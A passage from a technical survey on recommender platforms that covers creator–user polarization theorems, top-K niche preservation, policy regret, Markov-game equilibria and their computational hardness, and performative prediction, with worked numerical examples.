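Suppose a sports creator is at (1, 0) and a travel creator at (0, 1). One user is at (0.6, 0.8) and likes both topics, while another is at (−0.8, −0.6) and dislikes both. At $\kappa=1$, each has a 45% chance of seeing the sports creator. Suppose both do, with $f$ the dot product and $\eta_u=\eta_c=0.1$:

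- The fan moves to (0.636, 0.771), as in the earlier example with fixed content.
- The critic moves to (−0.88, −0.60), which rescales to (−0.826, −0.563).
- The creator averages the fan's taste and the reverse of the critic's, which gives (0.7, 0.7). Adding a tenth of that gives (1.07, 0.07), which rescales to (0.998, 0.065).

The fan's affinity for the creator rises from 0.60 to 0.69, and would have risen only to 0.64 if the creator had stood still. The critic's falls from −0.80 to −0.86. The fan, the critic and the creator are now closer to lying on a single line, with the critic at the opposite end from the other two. The travel creator had no audience and doesn't move.

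### One camp or two

The system is in consensus if every user and creator is within a small distance $R$ of one point $c$. It is bi-polarized if each of them is within $R$ of either $c$ or $-c$. The theorem assumes that

- every $p_{ij}$ is always at least some $p_0>0$,
- $|f|$ is at most 1, and at least some $L_f>0$ unless the user is exactly indifferent,
- $\eta_u<\tfrac12$ and $\eta_c\le\tfrac12\eta_uL_f$.

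Then the system eventually reaches consensus or bi-polarization with probability 1 from almost every starting point, however small $R$ is and however many dimensions taste has. The last condition stops creators from turning away from a fan faster than the fan can follow. For example, if $\eta_u=0.1$ and $L_f=0.5$, then $\eta_c$ can be at most 0.025.

The proof treats the system as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process with states that it can enter but never leave:

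1. Polarized states are absorbing. A user near $c$ who sees content near $c$ likes it and stays close. If she sees content near $-c$, she dislikes it, and moving away from it also keeps her near $c$. The same goes for creators.
2. From almost any state, some finite run of recommendations leads to a polarized one. With a single creator, the platform can simply keep showing that creator to everyone. Users who like the content converge on it and the rest converge on its opposite. With more creators, first bring the users and all but one creator into at most two camps. Then show the last creator to one user until the two nearly agree, and bring that user back to the others. Each repetition closes part of the gap between the last creator and a camp.
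3. With $m$ users, any particular set of recommendations has a probability of at least $p_0^m$ in each round. A run of $T$ rounds therefore has a probability of at least $p_0^{mT}$. The chance of missing it $K$ times in succession is at most $(1-p_0^{mT})^K$, which goes to zero as $K$ grows.

The argument gives almost no information about how long polarization takes. With 50 creators and $\kappa=1$, $p_0$ is about 0.0027. For ten users and a run of 100 rounds, step 3 guarantees a probability of only about $10^{-2568}$. Lin and colleagues do not establish the actual speed. In one of their simulations with three-dimensional tastes and $\kappa=1$, the system had polarized after 200 rounds.

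Varied recommendations can speed this up because they give creators similar audiences, which takes away a reason to remain distinct. Lin and colleagues explain that if the platform recommends at random, every creator hears from much the same mix of people and so moves in much the same direction.

### How short lists preserve niches

Top-K recommendation violates the theorem's first condition, because creators outside a user's top K have no chance of reaching her. Suppose 50 creators form five tight, well-separated groups of ten, every user is close to one group, and $K=10$. Each user then sees only the ten creators in her own group, so each group keeps its own consensus forever. In general, $n$ creators can form $\lfloor n/K\rfloor$ such stable groups.

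The result shows only that such groups can last, so Lin and colleagues used simulations to see whether they form. They measured three kinds of variety. Creator diversity is the average distance between creators. Recommendation diversity is the variance of what one user may see. Tendency to polarization is the average absolute dot product between creators, which is 1 if all of them are identical or opposite. For 50 creators with ten-dimensional tastes and $\kappa=1$, the results were:

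| K | Creator diversity | Recommendation diversity | Tendency to polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no limit) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

At $K=1$, the creators are about as spread out as 50 random directions, but each user sees only one kind of content.

The recommendation diversity of 0.42 in the first row looks better than it is. With two equal and opposite camps and $\kappa=1$, about 12% of what a user sees comes from the camp she dislikes, which alone produces a variance of 0.42. Creator diversity can also mislead. Two equal camps score about 1.00 because half of all pairs are at the maximum distance of 2, so a polarized system can score higher than a less polarized one, as the first two rows show.

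The simulations used $\eta_u=\eta_c=0.1$ and the dot product for $f$, which violate the theorem's conditions on speed and on $L_f$. Without a limit on recommendations, the system still polarized in nearly every run. Larger $\kappa$ slowed polarization, while faster movement by users or creators sped it up. Polarization was weaker when part of each user's vector stayed fixed, as age would. This may be one reason real platforms look less polarized than the theorem predicts.

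Lin and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 users and 2,000 creators whose starting positions came from a model trained on MovieLens ratings. At $\kappa=1$, the tendency to polarization was 1.00 without a limit, 0.90 at $K=1{,}000$, 0.41 at $K=500$ and 0.20 at $K=10$. Rewarding the recommender for varied feeds raised creator diversity but also the tendency to polarization, probably because it made the two camps more equal in size.

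Another way to limit recommendations is to exclude creators whose match with the user falls below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, $d+1$ stable groups are possible in $d$ dimensions, but they rarely form. On the MovieLens data, creator diversity fell to 0.02, so nearly everyone converged on a single point. This happened because users no longer saw anything they disliked, and nothing pushed anyone apart. A threshold of 0.707 gave a creator diversity of 1.40.

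Real platforms show each user a tiny part of their catalogue, which favours niches in this model. But many also show some content at random to learn about new items or users' interests. Even a little random content restores the theorem's first condition if it means every creator always has some chance of reaching every user. Polarization is then certain again, though it might take longer than any platform will last.

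### The platform as a controller

Variety does better in the tutorial by De Pasquale and colleagues, who treat the platform as a controller that steers users and creators, much as a thermostat steers the temperature of a room. In one example, a user's opinion $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and content with position $r$ changes it to

$$(1-\alpha)x+\alpha r$$

A platform that optimizes for engagement shows content at $r=1$ to users with opinions above 0.5 and content at $r=0$ to everyone else. Two groups that start on either side of 0.5 then drift to opposite extremes. If the platform makes 20% of the content random, a user in the upper group sees an average position of $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$. Her opinion therefore fluctuates around 0.9 instead of approaching 1, but engagement is lower.

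The two models give different results on variety partly because the random content in this model always covers the whole range, while the creators in Lin and colleagues' model may stop supplying it. The models also differ in how people react to content they dislike. In this model people move towards whatever they see, so an opposing view moderates them, whereas under Dean and Morgenstern's rule it pushes them further away. The feed experiments don't settle which reaction is more common.

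De Pasquale and colleagues' creators don't change their content, but they tend to leave if they get less than 10% of all exposure. Their example has two groups of 100 users and one of 10. Ratings of the three creators are:

| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Group 2** (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Group 3** (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

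If every user sees their favourite creator, total satisfaction is 189. But creator 2 gets under 5% of the exposure and probably leaves, after which the small group gets creator 1 instead and the total falls to 182. The platform can instead send 11 users from group 2 to creator 2. This raises creator 2's exposure to 10% and gives a total of 183.5, slightly higher than if creator 2 left. If the platform guarantees 10% to every creator, it must also show creator 3 to 21 users, and the total drops to 164.6.

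De Pasquale and colleagues therefore suggest making the guarantee depend on how much users value a creator's work, although a minimum for everyone may be worthwhile if an unpopular creator is the only source of some viewpoint. The platform can meet such targets over weeks by checking how far each group of creators is behind schedule and raising their items' scores in proportion. Sports creators, for example, can catch up at weekends, when more sports fans visit.

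How much creators post also matters. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* finds that a policy driven purely by relevance, with little exploration, satisfies users in the short term but makes the content pool less rich in the long term. In Lin and colleagues' model, stronger relevance keeps content varied, but every creator posts in every round regardless of audience.

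### Recommendations that follow a user's friends

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, add a social network to the loop. On a single topic, user $i$'s opinion changes to

$$\lambda_iu_i^0+(1-\lambda_i)\Big(\sum_jA_{ij}u_j+b_ic\Big)$$

where $u_i^0$ is her starting opinion, $\lambda_i$ is her stubbornness and $c$ is the content she sees. The weights $A_{ij}$ (on her own and her friends' current opinions) and $b_i$ (on the content) add up to 1. Creators adjust to their audiences in a similar way and can be stubborn too.

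An ordinary recommender picks content near the user's own opinion. Schüepp and colleagues' version picks content near the average opinion of everyone within $d$ steps of her in the network. At $d=1$, the average covers her and her direct connections, and at $d=2$ it also covers their connections. If her opinion is 0.6 and the average is 0.2, she gets content near 0.2.

In simulations with 600 users and 50 creators, matching content to users' own opinions ($d=0$) produced distinct clusters around creators. At $d=6$ the clusters weakened, but users were much less satisfied. The best compromise was $d=3$, where clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high.

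The theory behind this is weaker than the simulations suggest, because the full loop has only been simulated. Schüepp and colleagues proved that opinions settle if each creator's audience never changes, and that friends have more influence on the outcome when recommendations have less. The second result follows largely from the model's requirement that the weights add up to 1. Another result, that close matching locks users into fixed audiences, assumes that creators never move and users have no friends.

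These simulations seem to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found that close matching protects diversity. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of a good outcome. If users split into twenty tight groups, each with its own creators, polarization is low by Lin and colleagues' measure. Schüepp and colleagues measure how much closer people are to their own group than to the next one, so by their measure the same outcome is severe clustering. A platform has to choose between a wide range of content overall and users who aren't isolated from one another.

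### Rules in place of strategies

Creators in Lin and colleagues' model make no choices and follow the same update rule whether or not it benefits them. Users neither plan nor hide their tastes. The model is therefore a dynamical system, a set of rules that turns each state into the next, and not yet a game.

The creators' rule doesn't even reliably please an audience. Suppose a sports creator at (1, 0) has two viewers, a fan at (0.8, 0.6) and a critic at (−0.6, 0.8). Their ratings of sports average 0.10, but both would like travel, with an average rating of 0.70. The rule moves the creator towards the fan and away from the critic. Because the critic likes travel more than the fan does, the creator turns slightly away from travel, to about (1.00, −0.01), and the average rating falls to 0.09. Lin and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that the critic becomes less likely to see the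 creator again. That may be a good reason, but a strategic creator would compare this benefit with what they could gain from travel.

A creator who looked ahead would also expect the audience's preferences to change. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, a fan who keeps seeing sports videos comes to like them more even if the creator changes nothing. Such a creator has less reason to adapt to the audience and might keep to a niche. If many creators did so, content could stay varied where Lin and colleagues' theorem predicts collapse. But foresight could also harm users, since a creator paid for engagement might lead fans towards whatever is cheapest to make.

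Once users have split into two camps, at $c$ and $-c$, content at right angles to both has zero affinity with everyone. If the camps are equal and there are many creators, a creator who moved there alone would lose exposure at once, so creators who care only about the next round would stay. A patient creator could turn slightly toward it, wait for some fans to follow and turn again. Whether the creator benefits depends on how quickly fans follow, how much the creator values later rounds and whether rivals keep pulling the fans back.

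## When players cause the drift: games with a state

The tracking theorems assume that tastes drift regardless of what creators do. If today's content changes tomorrow's tastes, a creator's choice earns a payoff now and also changes the audience's tastes in every later round. Tastes are then a state, which carries over from round to round and can be changed by the players' actions.

### A loss that pays for itself

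In the earlier sports and travel game, 70% of users are sports fans and one creator always posts sports. The other creator earns 0.35 from sports and 0.30 from travel. We now assume that each round with travel videos lowers the share of sports fans, $x$, by 0.001 until the two groups are equal. Tastes don't change in rounds without travel videos.

Posting travel costs the creator 0.05 in the first round. After 50 rounds travel pays 0.35, as much as sports would have paid if the creator had never switched. The next 50 rounds make up for the earlier losses, so the creator is ahead after about 100. Over 1,000 rounds, the two plans compare as follows, with welfare judged by users' tastes at the time:

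| Creator's plan | Total earnings | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Always sports | 350 | 0.70 |
| Always travel | 480 | 1.00 |

Yet a creator who stays on sports has zero external regret. External regret keeps everything else as it happened, including $x=0.70$, so travel appears to yield 0.30 in every round and 300 in total.

External regret is also misleading for a creator who does switch from sports to travel. It compares what the travel videos earned with what sports videos would have earned from a sports audience already shrunk by the travel videos. The switch therefore appears to break even after about 67 rounds, when it actually takes 100.

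Policy regret corrects both mistakes. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, write a player's payoff in round $t$ as $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$, so that it can depend on everything the player has done. Policy regret is then

$$P(T)=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

apart from an expectation if the player randomises. The first sum is what the player would have earned by choosing $a$ from the very beginning, with all the reactions that would have followed. For the creator who stays on sports, policy regret is 130 after 1,000 rounds.

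A creator can't discover this by trying travel for a day, because one day's earnings are 0.30. Arora and colleagues describe a known remedy for environments that react only to the last $m$ actions, which is to hold each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds and run an ordinary no-regret method on the blocks. But against some opponents with unlimited memory, every method has policy regret proportional to $T$. The audience in the example never forgets, so testing travel for 200 rounds changes the audience permanently.

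Arora and colleagues also define a version that changes only the last $m$ actions before each round. For the creator on sports, a window of one round gives external regret, and travel looks worth 0.30. It looks worth 0.35 with a window of 51 rounds and reaches its full 0.50 only with 201. A measure with a one-month window can therefore miss an opportunity that takes half a year to develop.

### When low regret of one kind means high regret of the other

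A stricter measure sounds like one that would include the weaker one, but Arora and colleagues proved that policy regret and external regret can be incompatible. One of their examples translates into a creator who chooses between careful videos and clickbait, and a platform that may promote the creator. The creator earns:

| | Platform promotes | Platform doesn't promote |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful video** | 0.75 | 0 |
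| **Clickbait** | 1 | 0 |

The platform earns the same in all four cases. It promotes the creator after a careful video and stops after clickbait. A creator who always makes careful videos earns 0.75 per round and has no policy regret. But the creator's external regret grows by 0.25 per round, because clickbait would have earned 1 each round if the platform's promotions had stayed the same.

To keep external regret low, the creator can rarely make two careful videos in a row. The platform then promotes the creator in at most about half the rounds, and average earnings can't exceed 0.50. Hu and colleagues' removal rule fails on such creators for the same reason.

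Players with low policy regret approach what Arora and colleagues call a policy equilibrium. Each player has a rule for reacting to the other's recent actions, and neither would gain by switching to one fixed action, given how the other would react. Careful videos with constant promotion are a policy equilibrium here, but not a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), since the creator would gain by committing to clickbait if the platform didn't react. Every CCE of a two-player game is also a policy equilibrium, so the set of policy equilibria is strictly larger. Arora and colleagues leave open whether price of anarchy bounds for CCEs extend to policy equilibria.

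The conflict disappears when both players use stable learning methods. Arora and colleagues call a method stable if changing the opponent's last $m$ actions would change the method's behaviour only a little in total. Hedge and Exp3 are stable, with a total change of order $m\sqrt T$. If both players use stable methods with low external regret, both also have low policy regret for any fixed $m$.

This reassurance about rivals doesn't extend to audiences. Replacing $m$ sports videos with travel videos lowers $x$ by up to $0.001m$ at every point in the run, so the total change grows in proportion to $T$. Tastes therefore aren't stable in the sense the theorem requires.

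### The full game written out

Lloyd Shapley introduced a suitable framework in 1953, the stochastic game, which computer scientists also call a Markov game. In the version of Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, it consists of

$$\big(\mathcal S,\ (\mathcal A_i),\ \mathbb P,\ (r_i),\ \gamma,\ \mu\big)$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states, $\mathcal A_i$ the actions of player $i$, and $r_i(s,a)$ the payoff to player $i$ in state $s$ when the players choose $a$. The rule $\mathbb P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the first state.

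For a recommender platform, the state contains every user's tastes and the platform's records. The players are:

| Player | Action | Payoff in a round |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A pay rule and a choice of what each user sees | Rewards from users minus pay to creators |
| Creator | An item of content | Pay minus the cost of the item |
| User | Click, watch, rate or skip | Value of what she watches, by her current tastes |

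Players in a Markov game move simultaneously, whereas a platform announces its pay rule before creators make anything. Splitting each round into stages allows for this order, provided the state includes the current stage and the earlier moves. The transition rule can include any model of changing tastes, such as Dean and Morgenstern's, along with the platform's updates to its estimates.

A policy tells a player what to do in each situation. If all players follow the joint policy $\pi$ from state $s$, player $i$ gets

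$$V_i^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{h-1}r_i(s_h,a_h)\ \Big|\ s_1=s\Big]$$

This is an average of present and future payoffs that gives later rounds less weight. The equilibrium condition now applies to whole policies, so a creator who considers switching to travel also takes into account how the switch would change the audience. A policy is Markov if it depends only on the current state and possibly the round number, and stationary if it depends only on the current state.

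The game is much easier to write down than to solve. Even if the state contained only the share of users who prefer each of ten topics, in whole percentage points, it could take about 4.3 trillion values. Creators also can't see the state, but the standard learning results assume every player can.

### What players can learn

The best-known positive result comes from Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*. Their game runs in episodes of $H$ rounds, each of which starts from the same state. Every player keeps an estimate of the value of each state in each round, and a separate bandit algorithm for each of these combinations. In each round, a player

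1. picks an action using the bandit algorithm for the current state,
2. sees the payoff and the next state,
3. moves the value estimate for the current state towards the payoff plus the estimated value of the next state, with a bonus for states the player has rarely visited,
4. reports that payoff plus the next state's estimated value to the bandit algorithm, as a loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method accounts for the future in step 4. A travel video that earns little today still gets a good report if it leads to an audience the creator expects to earn more from.

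The players need no information about each other's actions. Jin and colleagues proved that they can compute an approximate CCE, with error at most $\varepsilon$ per episode, after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the largest number of actions any one player has. Earlier methods needed a number that grew with all the combinations of actions. With ten creators and ten topics, that is ten billion combinations, while $A$ is only 10.

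The bound is still enormous. The taste-shifting example has 201 possible values of $x$ and two actions. For episodes of 200 rounds and an error of 0.01 per round, the formula gives about 30 trillion episodes, ignoring constants. Even the general lower limit for games of this size, $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, is about 800 million episodes. A platform also can't reset its users' tastes after each episode, although starting with new users is similar.

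The equilibrium is a joint policy that the players form after the last episode, not what they do while they learn. They use a shared random seed to choose among policies they used earlier. This joint policy depends on past states, so it isn't Markov. Daskalakis and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that learns a CCE with Markov policies that vary by round. It also uses shared randomness.

Real platforms have no final round, so a stationary policy would be more natural. But Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game. Researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems. If the equilibrium must hold from every starting state, the problem is already this hard with two players who take turns, a discount factor of 1/2 and a fixed level of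 accuracy. If it must hold only on average over starting states, the proof for a fixed accuracy relies on an unproven conjecture, but hardness holds without the conjecture when the allowed error shrinks in proportion to $1/S$.

The proof depends on players taking turns. A CCE is normally easier to find than a Nash equilibrium because a referee can coordinate simultaneous moves. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous moves to coordinate, so the two kinds of equilibrium coincide.

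Creators care more about what they earn while learning than about a policy they could compute at the end. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked whether all players can keep regret low while they play. They measure each player's regret against the best single policy in hindsight, holding the other players' policies fixed. Because policies respond to the state, this comparison includes how a creator's alternative policy would have changed users' tastes within an episode and how rivals' policies would have responded to those tastes.

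Their answers are negative under three sets of conditions:

- With two players who use Markov policies, no polynomial-time method can guarantee each player low regret, unless PPAD problems are solvable in polynomial time.
- With three players, the same holds for policies that may depend on history, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised methods can't solve PPAD problems in polynomial time either.
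- If $m$ players don't know the game in advance, any method needs a number of episodes exponential in $m$, however much computing power it has.

The first two results hold even if one central program knows the game and chooses everybody's policies, as long as the players randomise independently. So, under the same assumption about PPAD, the policies V-learning uses while learning can't in general give every player low regret.

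Foster and colleagues measure each player's regret against policies that may use the whole history of the episode. Earlier work had shown that low regret is achievable when the benchmark includes only Markov policies. That weaker standard may suit creators who notice only their current audience, but a creator who remembers how rivals behaved last week can sometimes do better.

These are all worst-case results, and recommender games have special structure. Sometimes only one player moves the state, as when a platform shapes tastes by choosing from a fixed catalogue while creators compete on price. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, proved that finding a stationary Markov CCE is still PPAD-complete in this case, even with two players and two actions each. But no-regret learning becomes efficient, because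 the platform's policy alone determines how often each state occurs, so creators face a simpler problem once that policy is given. The learners reach a CCE in which a shared seed first selects everyone's stationary policies. Only a stationary Markov CCE, a single rule that makes fresh recommendations from the current state, remains hard to find.

Another helpful case is a game in which rivals affect a player only through a total or average. Exposure to one user under the softmax rule is an example, because a creator needs only the sum of the rivals' scores. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) gives a version of V-learning for such games, with the same growth in the number of episodes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still reports that, in general, CCEs with time-varying policies are learnable, while stationary ones are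 hard to compute.

### When tastes respond at once

The game has no state if tastes adjust fully to whatever creators are posting now. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) study games of this kind in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*. Each player makes a decision, such as choosing a prediction model, and all the decisions together determine the data each player then sees. A creator's decision is what to post, and the data are the audience's responses.

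These games can have two kinds of equilibrium. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each player's decision is best for the data that the current decisions produce. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's decision is best even after accounting for how a different decision would change the data. Suppose 70% of users want sports and the rest want travel when nobody posts travel, but the split becomes 50-50 as soon as somebody does. Two creators who both post sports share that audience and earn 0.35 each. This is a performatively stable equilibrium, because travel would earn only 0.30 with the current audience. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a creator who switched to travel would change the audience and earn 0.50.

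Players who keep adjusting to their latest data can reach a stable equilibrium if they don't affect the data too strongly. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the most that player $i$'s data can shift per unit change in everyone's decisions. Let $\beta_i$ measure how sharply the player's loss responds to changes, and $\alpha_i$ how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. As Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, state it, Narang and colleagues' condition is

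$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{\beta_i\varepsilon_i}{\alpha_i}\Big)^2}<1$$

To see what this means, let two creators each choose a position between 0 (pure sports) and 1 (pure travel), and let each try to match the average taste of a shared audience. If the creators are at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the average taste is

$$z=\tfrac12+k\big(\theta_1-\tfrac12\big)+k\big(\theta_2-\tfrac12\big)$$

With squared distance as the loss, the condition becomes $2|k|<1$. For $n$ creators it is $n|k|<1$, so when there are many creators, each one's influence must be small.

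If both creators start at the same position, their distance from the middle is multiplied by a constant factor each round. The factor depends on $k$ and on how far they move towards the audience's latest taste:

| Audience's reaction | Creators copy the latest taste | Creators move halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Mild liking for what it sees ($k=0.3$) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Strong liking for what it sees ($k=0.6$) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
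| Strong boredom ($k=-0.6$) | −1.2 | −0.1 |

In the first row, everyone settles in the middle. In the second, content and tastes push each other to an extreme. From a position of 0.6, creators who copy the audience reach pure travel in nine rounds, and moving in smaller steps only delays this. In the third row, creators overshoot. When the audience tires of travel, creators rush to sports, and the swings grow until they hit the ends of the range, unless creators move in smaller steps.

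*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies a model in which several agents try to predict the same outcome and their predictions influence it. Under suitable conditions, the agents settle at the best outcome. If they overshoot by updating too aggressively, the system can become unstable and even chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until long-run behaviour is practically unpredictable. The example with a shared audience is too simple to produce chaos, but it shows why caution matters when an audience reacts against what it has just seen.

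Farina and Perdomo do not need Narang and colleagues' condition because they judge the whole run of play instead of a single resting point. For example, a contrarian audience might want pure sports whenever content is more than halfway towards travel, and pure travel otherwise. A creator who copies the latest demand then flips between the extremes forever. A creator who follows the average of all past demand stays close to the middle, and no fixed position would have done noticeably better on the demand that occurred.

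They proved that this happens in general. If every player uses a no-regret method, a random draw from the rounds so far is approximately stable, with an error no larger than the highest average regret. This holds however strongly or abruptly the players influence the data. A similar result holds for a single learner even if the data depend on the whole history of decisions, as when a listener's tastes depend on years of playlists.

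The theorem is so general because stability is a weak requirement. Like external regret, it compares a player's decisions with alternatives on the data that occurred. A creator who stays on sports while $x$ remains at 0.70 meets this requirement perfectly. Farina and Perdomo point out that stable solutions can even be the worst possible ones, and they leave open what would make stable outcomes good.

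A Nash equilibrium would account for the creator's influence, but Narang and colleagues can find one efficiently only when the game is monotone, meaning that the players' incentives together move them towards it. Players who learn only from their own losses then need on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is how many numbers the players choose in total. This falls to $d/\varepsilon$ if the data shift linearly with everyone's decisions and players know, or can estimate, their own influence. Narang and colleagues treat users as part of the data and leave to future work a game in which users are strategic and the decision-makers compete.

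### When tastes change slowly

Users' tastes probably change more slowly than creators can adjust. If the difference in speed is large enough, one can analyse the game on two time scales, treating tastes as fixed while creators learn and then letting tastes drift in response to what the creators settle on.

The block argument behind Duvocelle and colleagues' tracking theorem also gives the error in the first step. If drifting tastes change payoffs by at most about $v$ per round, and creators restart a no-regret method every $v^{-2/3}$ rounds, the average error is of order

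$$v^{1/3}$$

Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for $v=0.001$, with blocks of 100 rounds, and 0.01 for $v=0.000001$, with blocks of 10,000 rounds. The result is the same when creators cause the drift, because the regret bounds for methods like Hedge also hold when payoffs depend on past play.

In the second step, the outcome can depend heavily on where $x$ starts. If $x$ starts at 0.70, both creators settle on sports, so nobody posts travel and tastes never move. If $x$ starts at 0.66 and the creators have divided the topics between them, travel videos keep appearing and $x$ falls to 0.50. Between 1/3 and 2/3 the game has several equilibria, so the slow path also depends on which one the creators reach.

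Temporary payments can therefore have permanent effects. With fixed tastes at $x=0.70$, the platform would have to pay a creator at least 0.05 per round forever to stay in travel. When travel videos create travel fans, the gap between sports and travel earnings shrinks, and the platform has to cover it for only 34 rounds, at a total cost of about 0.86. After that, $x$ is below 2/3 and travel pays better than sports without the platform's payments. Once $x$ reaches 0.50, welfare is 1.00 by users' new tastes and 0.80 by their original tastes, both higher than the original 0.70.

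Treating tastes as fixed is a mistake for creators who are patient enough to profit from changing them. A creator with discount factor $\gamma$ looks roughly $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. If travel videos shift $x$ by $v$ per round, moving to travel pays when

$$v\,h>0.05$$

approximately. At $v=0.001$, a horizon of a little over 50 rounds is enough, and at $v=0.0001$ it takes about 500. In general, if rivals don't react, a creator who ignores their own influence on tastes loses at most an amount proportional to $vh$. Slow drift alone doesn't make that small. A creator who cares equally about all future rounds loses 0.15 per round on average by staying on sports, however slowly tastes move.

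Rivals may react, and near a turning point a tiny change in tastes can make them switch topics. Patience also gives creators a reason to wait for each other. During the 200 rounds in which $x$ falls from 0.70 to 0.50, the travel creator earns 80 and the sports creator 120. Both want the travel audience built, but each would rather the other did it. Two patient creators might therefore stay on sports for a long time, although either would eventually gain by moving to travel.

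This approximation is least safe for the platform, because it usually expects to outlast most of its creators and it influences what every user sees. A platform that plans years ahead can find a shift in tastes worth pursuing even when the shift is too slow to matter to a creator planning next month's videos.
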